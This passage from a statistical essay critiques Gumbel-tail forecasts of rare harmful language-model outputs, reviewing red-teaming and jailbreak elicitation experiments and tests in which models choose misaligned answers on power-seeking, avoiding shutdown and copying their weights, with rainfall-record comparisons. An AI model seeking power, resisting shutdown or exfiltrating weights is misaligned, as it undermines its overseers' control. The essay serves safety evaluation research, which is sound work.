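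The long forecasts also rest on few trials. With 1,000 test queries per split, 100,000 queries are enough for nine non-overlapping splits at n = 10,000, but only one at n = 50,000 or more. Each entry in the last three columns therefore rests on at most 76 forecasts, one for each combination of topic and model. These forecasts are not independent, because a topic that is hard to forecast on one model may well be hard on the others. The deployment sets for 80,000 and 90,000 queries must also share most of their queries.

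### Behavior frequency: a narrow range of true values

The method seems to do best on frequency, where its log error of 0.8 means it was off by a factor of about 6, compared with about 4,500 for the baseline. For this test, Jones and colleagues drew 1,000 random test sets for each topic and scored the queries by their keyword probabilities.

However, the experiment could cover only a narrow range of true frequencies. It included forecasts only for cases in which fewer than 1/m of the queries crossed the threshold. Each true frequency came from at most 100,000 queries, so the smallest possible nonzero frequency was about one in 100,000. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the reported errors presumably leave out cases in which no query crossed the threshold. With m = 1,000, every true frequency would then lie between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³.

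Anyone who knew this range and always answered 10⁻⁴ would never have a log error above 1, and their average error would be 0.5 if the true values were spread evenly on the log scale. The Gumbel-tail method's error at this test size was 0.76. A real forecaster would not know the range and so could not rely on a constant answer, but the comparison shows that the experiment can reveal little about how well the method tells a one-in-10,000 behavior from a one-in-a-billion one. The baseline's error at the same test size was 4.04 because its forecasts fell far below the range, as one would expect if log survival bends down too early.

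Averaging the forecasts from all 1,000 test sets, on the log scale, cut the Gumbel-tail error to 0.37, so about half of the error came from which queries happened to be in each test set. A developer with a single test set of 1,000 queries cannot remove this part of the error by averaging. The log-normal error barely changed, from 4.04 to 3.93, because most of it was a consistent bias.

### Aggregate risk: the largest deployments reuse queries

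To test forecasts of aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by sampling the available queries with replacement. The mean log error of forecasts from 1,000 test queries rose slowly with deployment size, from 1.14 at 10,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000. Their setup also lists forecasts from 100 test queries, 5,000 times fewer than in the largest deployment, but their results table covers only forecasts from 1,000.

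Because the simulated deployments reuse queries, they contain nothing rarer than the rarest query in the pool. Jones and colleagues note that this slightly underestimates the aggregate risk beyond 100,000 queries. But the size of the underestimate depends on the tail, which is what they are trying to test. In the power law in p, queries rarer than one in 100,000 supply 95% of the average elicitation probability, and a typical pool of 100,000 would miss most of that. The experiment therefore cannot detect a heavy tail that begins beyond the rarest query in the pool, however many times it draws from the pool.

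### Counting harmful answers directly

Jones and colleagues ran their smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting the sampled answers that contained the keyword. They kept only cases in which each of the first 100 queries had an elicitation probability below 0.5. They had 10,000 queries and used test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployments of 1,000 to 10,000.

The mean log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of 1.5. The main text gives a mean absolute error of 0.172, but the appendix gives 0.12. Reusing the highest probability in the test as the forecast was less accurate, with an absolute error of 0.29 and a log error of 0.47.

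The log error is ten times smaller than in the fixed-sentence experiment, but these probabilities were much higher, and a probability near 1 leaves little room for a log error. The smaller error therefore doesn't mean that the tails were ten times straighter.

The most relevant cases for a developer were those in which the highest probability was below 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 in deployment. The forecast correctly warned of 75% of these cases and missed the rest, even though the deployments had no more than 10,000 queries. Reusing the test maximum as the forecast would have missed all of these cases.

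Counting also adds noise to the scores. If 1,000 queries all had p = 0.01 and each estimate came from 100 answers, the ten highest estimates would be about 0.04 or more, and a line fitted to them would extrapolate a tail that does not exist. The same noise raises the highest estimates in the deployment set, which can make the forecast look more accurate than it would if it were compared with the true probabilities.

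### Misaligned actions and red teaming

The experiments on misaligned actions replaced attackers with ordinary developers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up a model for a job such as sales or medical advice. Jones and colleagues then gave the model 107 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. Forty-one questions were about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown, and 33 about copying the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability of a system prompt was the probability that the model chose the misaligned answer under that prompt.

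The mean log error of 0.06 for worst-query risk covers all questions, including those that left little to forecast because some system prompt in the test had already made the model choose the misaligned answer. On questions where the test maximum stayed below 0.5, the log error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. The absolute errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18.

On a measure that combined the answers to ten questions, the baseline had the smaller mean absolute error, 0.056 against 0.073. The Gumbel-tail method still had a slightly smaller log error, 0.10 against 0.14. A normal distribution may suit combined scores better than single ones, but the experiment does not test this.

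These questions are short and artificial, and each offers only two answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two options may differ from its behavior in an open-ended task.

Another test used the forecasts to choose how a red-teamer should spend a fixed budget, either on many queries from a cheap model or on fewer from an expensive one. The better option was the one that produced the higher worst-query risk. Across 223 settings, the forecasts picked it 63% of the time, while always picking the option that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

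### Which way the errors lean

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for the baseline. For misaligned actions, it underestimated in 24% of the forecasts for single questions and 22% of those for groups of ten questions. The baseline underestimated in about 80% of the forecasts for groups of ten. Jones and colleagues point out that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time.

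For a safety forecast, erring high is better than erring low. But the high forecasts are weak evidence about the tail, because the ten-point fit is biased upward even when log survival is exactly straight. Based on Schwarzer and Niekum's figures, that bias is about a third of the forecast's standard deviation for a deployment 20 times the size of the test. If the errors were normally distributed, about 37% of forecasts would then be too low. The misuse result of 34% is close to this, so thin tails aren't needed to explain it. Straight tails could produce it, and so could a mix of topics, some with thin tails and some with heavy ones.

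The results for longer forecasts support the same conclusion. For single questions with 100 test queries, the share of underestimates falls from 27% at n = 10,000 to 17% at n = 90,000. A straight tail would produce this decline, as well as the growing overestimates in the red-teaming experiment. A tail that bent strongly upwards would have made the share of underestimates rise.

The share of forecasts that are too low does not show how far off they are. If a third are too low, the average over all topics does little to reassure a developer whose forecast is in that third. The published summary does not separate the very poor forecasts that were too high from those that were too low.

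### From 90,000 queries to billions

Jones and colleagues understate the distance to billions of queries when they call it only slightly more extrapolation. Their worst-query forecasts reach at most 900 times the test size, and only from a test of 100 queries. From 1,000 queries, the longest forecast reaches 90 times the test size, or just under two powers of ten. A deployment of a billion queries is six powers of ten beyond the same test. Measured in powers of ten, that is about three times as far as their longest forecast from 1,000 queries, and a steady bend would make the error in the score about nine times as large.

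The tails from the earlier examples show whether success at 90,000 queries would settle the matter. All three columns pass through the two test quantiles of the fit by hand:

| n | Normal scores | Straight line in ψ | Straight line in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0099 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0029 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0098 | 0.086 | 0.999999 |

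At 100,000 queries, the first two columns differ by 0.5 on the log scale and the last two by 1.4. The misuse experiment, with 1,000 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, had a mean log error of 1.2. With errors of that size, the method could have performed as well as it did whichever of the three tails was correct. At a billion queries, the most dangerous query would produce the behavior about once in 100 attempts under one tail and almost every time under another.

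The experiments support the method for deployments up to about 100 times the size of the test, on queries from a single generator. Jones and colleagues did not test larger deployments because generating millions or billions of queries was too expensive. That is a good reason, but the experiments still don't cover the deployment sizes that motivated the method.

### Real user prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts from real users instead of generated ones. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and scored each by the probability that the model's answer began with an offensive word.

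The tests covered eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecast of the highest deployment score was too low for all eleven, and the results showed no trend with model size.

One case they show in detail used Qwen3-0.6B, with 250 prompts in the test and 2,050 in the deployment. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 powers of ten), although the deployment was only about eight times the size of the test. They chose this case to illustrate a large error; it was the ninth-largest underestimate among 40 sets of prompts. They also fitted the line to the 50 highest scores instead of ten. Those 50 scores are the top fifth of the test, which extends well below what most people would call the tail, so part of the error may come from the shape of the distribution below the tail.

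All eleven forecasts were underestimates, which is hard to attribute to chance. If the tail were straight, the upward bias of the ten-point fit would make this result even less likely. But the models answered prompts from the same collection. A small group of prompts that invites an offensive first word from any model would raise the top scores of all eleven, so the result is closer to one strong observation than to eleven separate ones.

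Such a group would also explain why the two sets of experiments disagree. Real prompts cover many topics and styles, while the generated queries for one topic resemble each other, and mixing different kinds of prompts tends to bend log survival upwards. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. They used different models, and one set had much smaller deployments and a score based only on whether the first word was offensive, which is a much milder failure than instructions for a weapon. Isolating the cause would require testing the same models for the same behavior on both generated and real prompts.

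Still, given the WildChat result, the 34% is evidence of a tendency to overestimate only for the queries that Jones and colleagues tested. A developer cannot count on that tendency as a safety margin for other traffic.

### New wordings of known requests

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often any harmful answer appears, rather than how often one fixed sentence does, and they do not extrapolate. For most of the 313 harmful queries they tested, estimates from 1,000 such samples agreed with estimates from 10,000 direct samples of the original model. Some estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², are far too small to check this way, because 10,000 direct samples can hardly confirm anything below 10⁻⁴.

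Rewording a query could shift its estimate by several powers of ten, as in the example about xenophobic attitudes. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates would exaggerate this effect, so they checked it with direct sampling. They took 100 queries and drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the wording with the highest estimate. The share of queries with at least one harmful answer was:

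| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

This means the tail depends on wording as well as subject. A test with one wording for each request covers the subjects but leaves out most of the variation in wording, so it will miss some of the highest scores.

The same paper's successful forecast for unseen queries needs a similar qualification. The queries were paraphrases of only 309 originals, 25 for each, and a random 70% of the paraphrases formed the deployment set. If the split ignored which original a paraphrase came from, the chance that all 25 paraphrases of a given original landed in the deployment set was 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500. In that case, nearly every deployment query had other paraphrases of the same original in the evaluation set, and the forecast was tested on new wordings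 of requests already evaluated. Keeping all paraphrases of an original in the same set would have tested the forecast on new requests.

The forecast also did not use an extreme-value family, so it supports measuring elicitation probabilities carefully but is not evidence for or against the Gumbel-tail line.

### Success rates near zero

Other experiments sample each query repeatedly and count how many queries have produced the behavior at least once after k attempts. These results depend on the lower end of the distribution of elicitation probabilities, while the forecasts of rare failures they resemble depend on the upper end. A query with elicitation probability p fails to produce the behavior in k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which is close to e^(−kp) when p is small. When k is large, nearly all the queries that have not yet produced the behavior have p below about 1/k.

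Suppose that the fraction of queries with p below x is Cx^β for small x. Averaging e^(−kp) over the queries gives

share still resisting after k attempts ≈ C · Γ(β + 1) · k^(−β)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which contributes only a constant. The share falls as a power of k, although each query's own chance of resisting falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this argument to explain power laws in repeated attempts at mathematics problems and jailbreaks. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a related model, the beta-binomial, to predict the success of many jailbreak attempts from a few.

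In the beta distribution behind that model, β controls how many queries lie near p = 0, and γ controls how many lie near p = 1. For small ε, the chance that p is within ε of 1 is proportional to ε^γ. This is a reversed Weibull tail in p, which corresponds to an exponential tail in ψ with σ = 1/γ. A beta distribution therefore implies a straight line in ψ at high enough scores, but the line's slope depends on γ, and data on queries that resist thousands of attempts contain almost no information about γ. So a good power-law fit in repeated sampling is no evidence for the Gumbel-tail method, even though both involve power laws and jailbreaks.

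### No direct comparison of the families

The obvious experiment is to fit a Gumbel-type tail and a Fréchet-type tail to the same elicitation scores and compare their forecasts on held-out queries. No one appears to have published this comparison, although a small one could easily have escaped notice. In their September 2026 survey of rare-event work on language models, Eshra and colleagues cited only the work of Jones and colleagues as an example of forecasting extreme outcomes by extrapolation.

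The closest earlier work, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), estimated how often a randomly generated prompt would make a particular token the model's top choice. It compared importance sampling with distributions fitted on a different scale, the model's logits, which are the raw scores the model converts into token probabilities. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat plain sampling. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, the paper estimated the frequency of an output, not the highest risk of any single query, so its results do not show which extreme-value family best forecasts that risk.

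Schwarzer and Niekum included a generalized Pareto fit, which has a free shape parameter, among several alternative forecasters in their password experiment. They used it to check whether training a model to be predictable by the Gumbel-tail method also made it more predictable by other methods. It did, but this does not show which method better forecasts a model without this training.

Zhou's fits to toxicity scores are the closest to a test of the families, and they mainly show how much the estimated family depends on the scale of the scores. For the top 5% of the raw scores, which run from 0 to 1, the estimated shapes were between 0.9 and 1.2. These values would indicate extremely heavy Fréchet tails, but a goodness-of-fit test rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for three of the four models. The log-odds fits to the top 1% had shapes near or below zero and passed the test for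 all four models. Zhou concludes that the heavy tails were an artifact of scores piling up just below 1.

However, a tail with a shape near zero in log odds has a larger shape in ψ when p is small. Converting to ψ adds h/(−log p) to the local shape, where h is the reciprocal hazard rate on the log-odds scale. In the comparison of scales, the line in log odds had h = 2, so its local shape in ψ was 2/13.8, or 0.14, at p = 10⁻⁶. If elicitation probabilities behaved like the toxicity scores and had straight tails in log odds, the Gumbel-tail forecast from such low probabilities would be too low. For scores near 1, the two scales nearly coincide, so the shape is about the same in both.

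Zhou also scored the same completions by their improbability under another language model, a measure with no upper limit. The estimated shape parameters for the top 5% ranged from −0.35 to 0.13, and the test rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for every model. Neither a Gumbel nor a Fréchet tail described these scores at the thresholds he tried.

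## Can a small evaluation reveal that the family is wrong?

There is no published comparison of the families, so a developer could try to estimate the shape parameter ξ from the test instead of setting it to zero. But an estimate from ten scores is far too uncertain to distinguish a straight tail (ξ = 0) from the alternatives, and using more scores from the same test means including queries from outside the tail.

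### How many scores it takes to estimate ξ

The usual approach fits a generalized Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood to the k excesses over a threshold. As *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index* proves, the estimate of ξ is approximately normally distributed when k is large. Its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is then

(1 + ξ)/√k, for ξ above −1/2

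With ten excesses and a true ξ of zero, the standard error of the estimated ξ is 0.32. A developer who estimates ξ = 0 from ten excesses therefore has a 95% interval from about −0.62 to 0.62. Over the range of the test, all five tails in the earlier comparison have shapes inside this interval, but their worst-query risks for a million queries ran from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.

The formula also gives the number of excesses needed to tell a particular shape from zero:

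| True ξ | Excesses that put it two standard errors from zero | Excesses that detect it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 106 |
| 0.145 | 190 | 418 |

The first row is the Fréchet example, and 0.145 is the local shape of the power law in p at n = 1,000. The values in the middle column are minimums, because even with 44 excesses and a true ξ of 0.3, about half of all estimates fall below the two-standard-error mark. With ten excesses, about four in five do, though this figure is rough because the formula describes large samples.

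Other estimators have the same difficulty. *Heavy Tail Modeling and Teletraffic Data* (Resnick, 1997) describes de Haan's moment estimator, whose standard error is √((1 + ξ²)/k) for ξ ≥ 0. At ξ = 0 and k = 10, this is again 0.32. The moment estimator also takes logarithms of the observations, so it cannot handle negative scores like those in the fit by hand. Adding a constant to make the scores positive changes the estimate.

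Pooling several topics would help more. Jones and colleagues had 19 topics, and ten scores from each would supply 190 excesses. But fitting the pooled data would give a single ξ for all the topics, and a value near zero could come from a mix of thin and heavy tails.

### Why not use more of the test?

A test of 1,000 queries produces 1,000 scores, so a developer can get 44 or 190 excesses by lowering the threshold. Engelke and colleagues call the number of excesses, k, the effective sample size and describe choosing it as a trade-off between bias and variance. A lower threshold reduces the random error, but the generalized Pareto approximation holds only near the upper end of the distribution. As the threshold falls, the fit increasingly describes ordinary queries.

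The next table shows this for 1,000 test queries. The last two columns give the local shape at the threshold, which is roughly what a fit above that threshold estimates:

| Scores used | Share of the test | Standard error at ξ = 0 | Power law in p | Normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.32 | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| 44 | 4.4% | 0.15 | 0.09 | −0.19 |
| 190 | 19% | 0.07 | 0.08 | −0.38 |

For the power law, both the standard error and the shape shrink as the developer adds scores. Even with 190 scores, the shape is only about one standard error from zero. The calculation that gave 190 excesses assumed a shape of 0.145, which this tail reaches only at the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds. Collecting 190 scores above that level would take 190,000 queries.

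Normal scores cause the opposite problem. With 190 scores, the developer would correctly find that the local shape is negative, but its value of −0.38 is a poor guide to the far tail, where the local shape is −0.04 at n = 1 million. A generalized Pareto tail with a shape of −0.38 and the local scale at the same threshold ends at 2.70, but one normal draw in 1,000 exceeds 3.09.

In both cases the fit estimates the shape from the wrong part of the distribution, and it would also miss a rare group of queries absent from the test.

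### Threshold plots

Statisticians often choose the threshold by looking at graphs. A *threshold-stability plot* shows the estimated ξ for a range of thresholds. If the tail follows a generalized Pareto distribution above some level, the estimates should stay constant above that level, apart from noise. The scale σ changes with the threshold u, but σ − ξu should also stay constant. The analyst picks the lowest threshold above which the estimates of ξ and σ − ξu both look flat.

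A *mean-excess plot* shows the average excess over u for each u. If the tail is generalized Pareto above u₀ with scale σ, and ξ is below 1, this average is

(σ + ξ(u − u₀))/(1 − ξ)

The plot is therefore a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). It is level for an exponential tail, rises for a Fréchet tail and falls for a reversed Weibull tail.

Both plots are useful with hundreds of excesses but show little with ten. In the Fréchet example with ξ = 0.3, the mean excess doubles from 0.43 at the level that 1% of queries exceed to 0.86 at the level that 0.1% exceed. But a test of 1,000 queries has only about one score above the second level, so the mean excess there is a single observation. For an exponential tail, the standard deviation of a single excess is as large as its mean, so the estimated mean excess will often appear to rise or fall just as steeply even though the true value is constant.

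A flat stretch of the plot can also mislead, because estimates at neighboring thresholds share most of their data. The top few scores enter every estimate, so one unusual score among them can shift many neighboring estimates in the same direction.

Even a large sample does not guarantee a readable plot. Resnick shows three examples that he says are known as the "Hill Horror Plot", after the Hill estimator for power-law tails. One uses 10,000 simulated values from a tail that falls like (log x)¹⁰/x, whose true exponent is 1. The estimates are far from 1 at every threshold because the estimator absorbs the logarithmic factor into the exponent. Resnick warns that the bias can be "outrageous" even with a million observations when the distribution is far from a pure power law. Smoothing makes such a plot easier to read, but he notes that it cannot correct the bias.

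### The error in the fitted slope

Even if the tail is straight and the developer needs only its slope, the ten-point regression estimates that slope poorly, and the standard error from ordinary regression software is far too small.

The software assumes that each point departs from the line independently of the others, which ranked scores do not. In an exponential tail with scale σ, the gap between the i-th and the (i + 1)-th highest score is

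σEᵢ/i

where the Eᵢ are independent exponential draws with mean 1. Each score is the sum of all the gaps below it. An unusually wide gap between the third and fourth scores therefore lifts the top three together. Neighboring points err in the same direction, so they can lie close to a line that has the wrong slope. The gaps also differ in size. The top one averages σ, while the one between the ninth and tenth scores averages σ/9, so most of the noise comes from the first few scores.

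Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *Rank-1/2*, measured the consequences for economists' regressions of log rank on log size, which have the same structure. They simulated 10,000 samples from an exact power law with exponent 1 and fitted a line to the 50 largest values in each. The software's standard error averaged 0.024, but the slopes actually had a standard deviation of 0.185, almost eight times as large. They prove that the relative error of the slope is approximately

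√(2/k)

for large k, whichever of the two variables the regression predicts. Kratz and Resnick (1996), in *The Q-Q estimator and heavy tails*, had earlier studied the version that predicts the log of the observation, and Resnick gives the same large-sample variance for it.

The formula gives 20% at k = 50 and 45% at k = 10. The simulations do not go below 50 points, but the value for ten can be calculated directly from the gaps above. If the regression predicts the score from log survival, the standard deviation of the fitted scale is 49% of the true scale, which is close to the formula's 45%.

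The next table applies an error of 45% in either direction to the fit by hand. It changes the scale, σ = −1/a, and keeps the highest test quantile at 10⁻⁶:

| Fitted scale | Forecast for n = 100,000 | Forecast for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% too low | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Correct | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0029 |
| 45% too high | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.019 |

The range from one standard error below the forecast to one above it spans a factor of nearly 60 at 100,000 queries and 100 at a million. If the power law in p were the true tail, the correct forecast at 100,000 queries would be 0.01, about two standard errors above the original forecast. A developer who later saw a query with p = 0.01 could not tell whether the original forecast was too low because the family was wrong or because the ten scores were an unlucky sample.

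These ranges are still too narrow, because they hold the highest test quantile fixed. In a real test, the line's position varies as well as its slope. For the regression that predicts the score, including both sources of variation raises the standard deviation of the forecast score at 100,000 queries from 0.26 to 0.41. The shortfall from the power law at 100,000 queries was 0.52, so noise and the wrong family produce errors of similar size.

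A better estimator of σ removes some of the noise. *Generalized least-squares estimators for the thickness of heavy tails* (Aban and Meerschaert, 2004) accounts for the correlation between ranked observations and derives the most precise unbiased estimator for an exponential tail. This estimator is the sum of the excesses over the lowest of the k scores, divided by k − 1. Its variance is typically about half that of the rank regression. With ten scores its error is still 33%, so the forecast for 100,000 queries ranges from about 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻³.

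Jones and colleagues published their forecasts without error bars and listed uncertainty estimates as future work.

### Why a high R² is weak evidence

Ten points that lie almost exactly on the line are only weak evidence that the family is right. The usual measure of straightness is R², the squared correlation between the two variables, which is 1 for a perfect straight line. Sorting alone makes the correlation high, because log survival must fall each time the score rises.

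To see how little R² distinguishes between tails, put ten scores at the exact quantiles that correspond to survival probabilities of 1/1,001 to 10/1,001, with no noise at all:

| True tail | ξ | R² of the ten-point fit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential scores | 0 | 1 |
| Power law in p | 0.11 to 0.145 over this range | 0.998 |
| Fréchet scores | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Uniform scores | −1 | 0.91 |

The power law makes the forecast for a million queries 340 times too low but lowers R² by only 0.002. Even uniform scores, which stop abruptly at a maximum, give an R² high enough that many people would consider the fit good.

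Random draws from a perfectly straight tail usually have a lower R² than the two heavy tails in the table. Gabaix and Ibragimov's figures for 50 points imply a typical R² of about 0.97 for such draws. A developer who accepted a straight-line fit only when R² exceeded 0.98 would reject many straight tails and could accept a heavy one.

Jones and colleagues plotted the quantiles from their repeated-sampling experiment and judged them "frequently qualitatively linear" for large enough n, with many but not all following the expected pattern. The plots used up to 10,000 queries, so they are better evidence than ten points from a single test. But they cover only the range of the data, and the tails in the table differ mainly beyond that range.

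The same problem occurs with survival times in medicine. Janotti, Henriques-Rodrigues and Pedroso de Lima (2026), in *Long-Term Tail Modeling in Survival Analysis via Extended Generalized Pareto Distributions*, fitted three versions of a model to data on bladder cancer recurrence and heart failure. Versions that fitted the observed data about equally well gave markedly different tail shapes and long-term predictions.

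### Scores from a few hundred answers

So far, the developer has known every elicitation probability exactly, but a developer who counts harmful answers has only an estimate for each query.

A query that produces no harmful answers has no finite score, and this is common when p is small. With p = 0.001, 100 attempts produce no harmful answers 90% of the time, and 500 attempts produce none 61% of the time. In the fit by hand, where the highest probability was 10⁻⁶, even 500 answers to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly include no harmful ones. Counting therefore works only for behaviors that are fairly common on at least ten test queries, unless the developer uses a technique such as importance sampling.

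With 100 answers, the nonzero estimates come in steps of 0.01. The two lowest, 0.01 and 0.02, are 0.16 apart in score, which is more than the scale of the line fitted by hand (0.125). Several of the top ten queries will often share the same count, which makes their order in the ranking arbitrary.

Choosing the highest estimates also biases them upward, because a query is more likely to reach the top ten if its sample happened to contain more harmful answers than usual. In the earlier case of 1,000 queries that all have p = 0.01, with 100 answers per query, the top ten typically consists of three queries with five harmful answers and seven with four. Extrapolating the ten-point line through these estimates gives a worst-query risk of 0.11 for 100,000 queries and 0.14 for a million, although the true value is 0.01 in both cases.

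Drawing more answers per query reduces the bias but does not remove it. With 500, the ten highest estimates would still be about 0.022 or more. A developer could draw new answers for the ten selected queries and score them using only those answers. This removes the selection bias, although some of the ten may not be among the queries with the highest true scores.

Jones and colleagues suggest stopping sampling for queries that look unlikely to reach the top ten. This saves computation, but it can discard dangerous queries early. A query with p = 0.05 has a 36% chance of producing no harmful answer in its first 20 attempts.

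Selection bias pushes the forecast up, while a heavy tail makes it too low. The two errors can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast at one deployment size does not show that the fitted family is right. Their balance will change with the number of answers per query and how far the forecast extrapolates.

### Paraphrases of the same query

All the standard errors above assume that the test queries are independent draws from the deployment distribution. Similar queries do not violate this assumption by themselves. If some of Jones and colleagues' generated queries were nearly identical, that was a property of the distribution they sampled from.

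The assumption that scores are independent fails when a developer writes a few queries and paraphrases them to enlarge the test. Suppose 1,000 test queries consist of 250 originals in four wordings each, and the wording doesn't affect the score. The ten highest scores then come from only three originals. Putting k = 3 into √(2/k) gives an error of 82%, instead of 45% for k = 10, though the formula is only a rough guide for so few points. With 25 wordings of each original, all ten scores would come from one original and be equal, so there would be no slope to fit.

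Real paraphrases add some information beyond the original queries, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query can change its elicitation probability by several powers of ten. The effective sample size therefore lies between the number of originals and the number of queries, depending on how strongly the highest scores cluster within the same originals. Ten scores are too few to measure that clustering well.

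Dependence between observations can distort both the estimated slope and its standard error. In one set of Gabaix and Ibragimov's simulations, each value carried over 80% of the previous one, so large values came in runs. For the 50 largest values, the corrected formula gave a standard error of 0.30, but the actual standard deviation was 0.56. The average slope was 1.49 instead of 1. A set of paraphrases differs from a time series, but in both, extreme values tend to occur together, and the formula treats them as independent.

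## Does experience with floods, software timing and image classifiers carry over?

Hydrologists, software engineers and image-classifier researchers have all had to choose an extreme-value family, and each group has argued over the choice. The mathematics carries over to elicitation scores because the theorems do not depend on what the numbers measure, but the shapes estimated in those fields do not carry over. The practical lessons apply only in part, because language model queries are much easier to collect than rainfall records but can change much faster.

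### Long rainfall records

Engineers who design dams need to know how much rain could fall in a day. They often take the rainfall on the wettest day of each year, fit an extreme-value distribution to these annual maxima and extrapolate. This gives a rainfall depth with a stated *return period*, the average number of years between exceedances. A depth with a return period of 10,000 years is the tail quantile Q(10,000) of the annual maxima.

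The Gumbel distribution was long the standard choice for extreme rainfall. In *Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall*, Koutsoyiannis (2004) suggests it was popular because the calculations are simple, the fit is a straight line on a suitable graph, and many common distributions belong to the Gumbel domain. The same reasons would also recommend the Gumbel-tail method. But he objects that the Gumbel distribution gives a smaller design rainfall than any Fréchet distribution, and so a higher risk.

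To test the choice, he collected 169 daily rainfall records from Europe and the United States, each with at least 100 years of data. Maximum likelihood estimates of ξ averaged 0.10 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.30, with 91% above zero. But when he simulated 169 records that all had the same ξ, the estimates varied almost as much, so most of the variation between the real records could be noise.

He then divided each record by its average, with a correction for outliers, and pooled them into one sample of 18,065 annual maxima. Even this sample did not determine the shape precisely. Three common fitting methods gave values from 0.09 to 0.13, and all three fits were too low for return periods above 500 years. A fourth method, which gave more weight to the highest values, gave a shape of 0.15 and matched those values better.

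For the 143-year record from Athens, the Gumbel fit gives half the rainfall depth of the Fréchet-type fit at a return period of 20,000 years. The fits differ far more on frequency. An earlier study had estimated the "probable maximum precipitation" for Athens at 424 mm in a day. The Fréchet-type fits give this depth a return period of 37,000 to 300,000 years, depending on the fitting method, while the Gumbel fit gives 40 billion years. If the Fréchet-type fits are right, the Gumbel fit makes the frequency at least 100,000 times too low. Likewise, the wrong family distorts forecasts of behavior frequency far more than forecasts of worst-query risk.

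No one can check a return period of 20,000 years against 143 years of data. Koutsoyiannis bases his case on the pooled sample, where the Gumbel fit is visibly too low for return periods beyond about 50 years. For shorter return periods the two families differ little, and he accepts that the choice is unimportant for city drains designed for 5 or 10 years. But dam designers must plan for a flood with a return period of about 10,000 years to keep the chance of overtopping below 1% over 100 years.

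### Why the Gumbel distribution looked right

Koutsoyiannis suspects that the Gumbel distribution became popular partly because most rainfall records are short. When he simulated 30 years of data with a true shape of 0.15, one standard method estimated a shape of almost zero, and a test based on another method failed to reject the Gumbel distribution in 75% of cases.

*The battle of extreme value distributions* (Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis, 2013) examined the effect of record length using 15,137 records from around the world, covering 40 to 163 years. The average estimated shape rose from 0.077 for records of 40 to 50 years to 0.116 for records of more than 120 years, and the share of positive estimates rose from 72% to 91%.

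They also cut 5,049 of the longer records into pieces of equal length. The curve they fitted to the results puts the average estimate at about 0.04 for ten-year pieces, 0.11 for 100-year pieces and 0.114 for records of unlimited length. Their formula gives the ten-year estimates a standard deviation of about 0.30, close to the standard error of 0.32 for ten excesses, although annual maxima and excesses are different kinds of data.

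After correcting for record length, Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis conclude that the true shape parameters vary around 0.114 with a standard deviation of 0.045. The Fréchet family therefore describes annual rainfall maxima better than the Gumbel family almost everywhere. This does not prove that rainfall has a power-law tail, because a positive local shape would give the same result even without one.

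In their example, rainfall on wet days follows a generalized gamma distribution, which fits many records well and belongs to the Gumbel domain. With 87 wet days a year, the best-fitting shape for the annual maximum is 0.10. The Gumbel fit is much too low at long return periods, while the Fréchet-type fit is somewhat too high. They report that convergence to the Gumbel limit is still unsatisfactory when the maximum is taken over ten million days. The formula for local shape is consistent with these results, giving 0.12 at n = 87 and 0.04 at n = 10 million for this distribution.

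Other evidence points to a tail heavier than engineers usually assume. Papalexiou, Koutsoyiannis and Makropoulos compared four kinds of tail on 15,029 daily records and found that the heavier ones fit the observed extremes better than the lighter ones in common use.

### What rainfall can teach a forecaster of language models

Rainfall records confirm two results that extreme-value theory predicts for any kind of data. A Gumbel fit can be inaccurate even when the underlying distribution is in the Gumbel domain of attraction, and a small sample can make a positive shape parameter look like zero. Neither result shows whether the shape parameter for elicitation scores is positive or negative.

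The value 0.114 describes rainfall, and it depends on the climate, on measuring rain over a day and on using depth rather than a power of depth. Elicitation scores have no such physical origin, and switching from ψ to log odds would change their shape. Using 0.114 for them would also change the forecast greatly. If the scores in the fit by hand matched both test quantiles and had a constant shape of 0.114 beyond them, the worst-query risk at a million queries would be 0.045, about 15 times the Gumbel-tail forecast of 0.0029.

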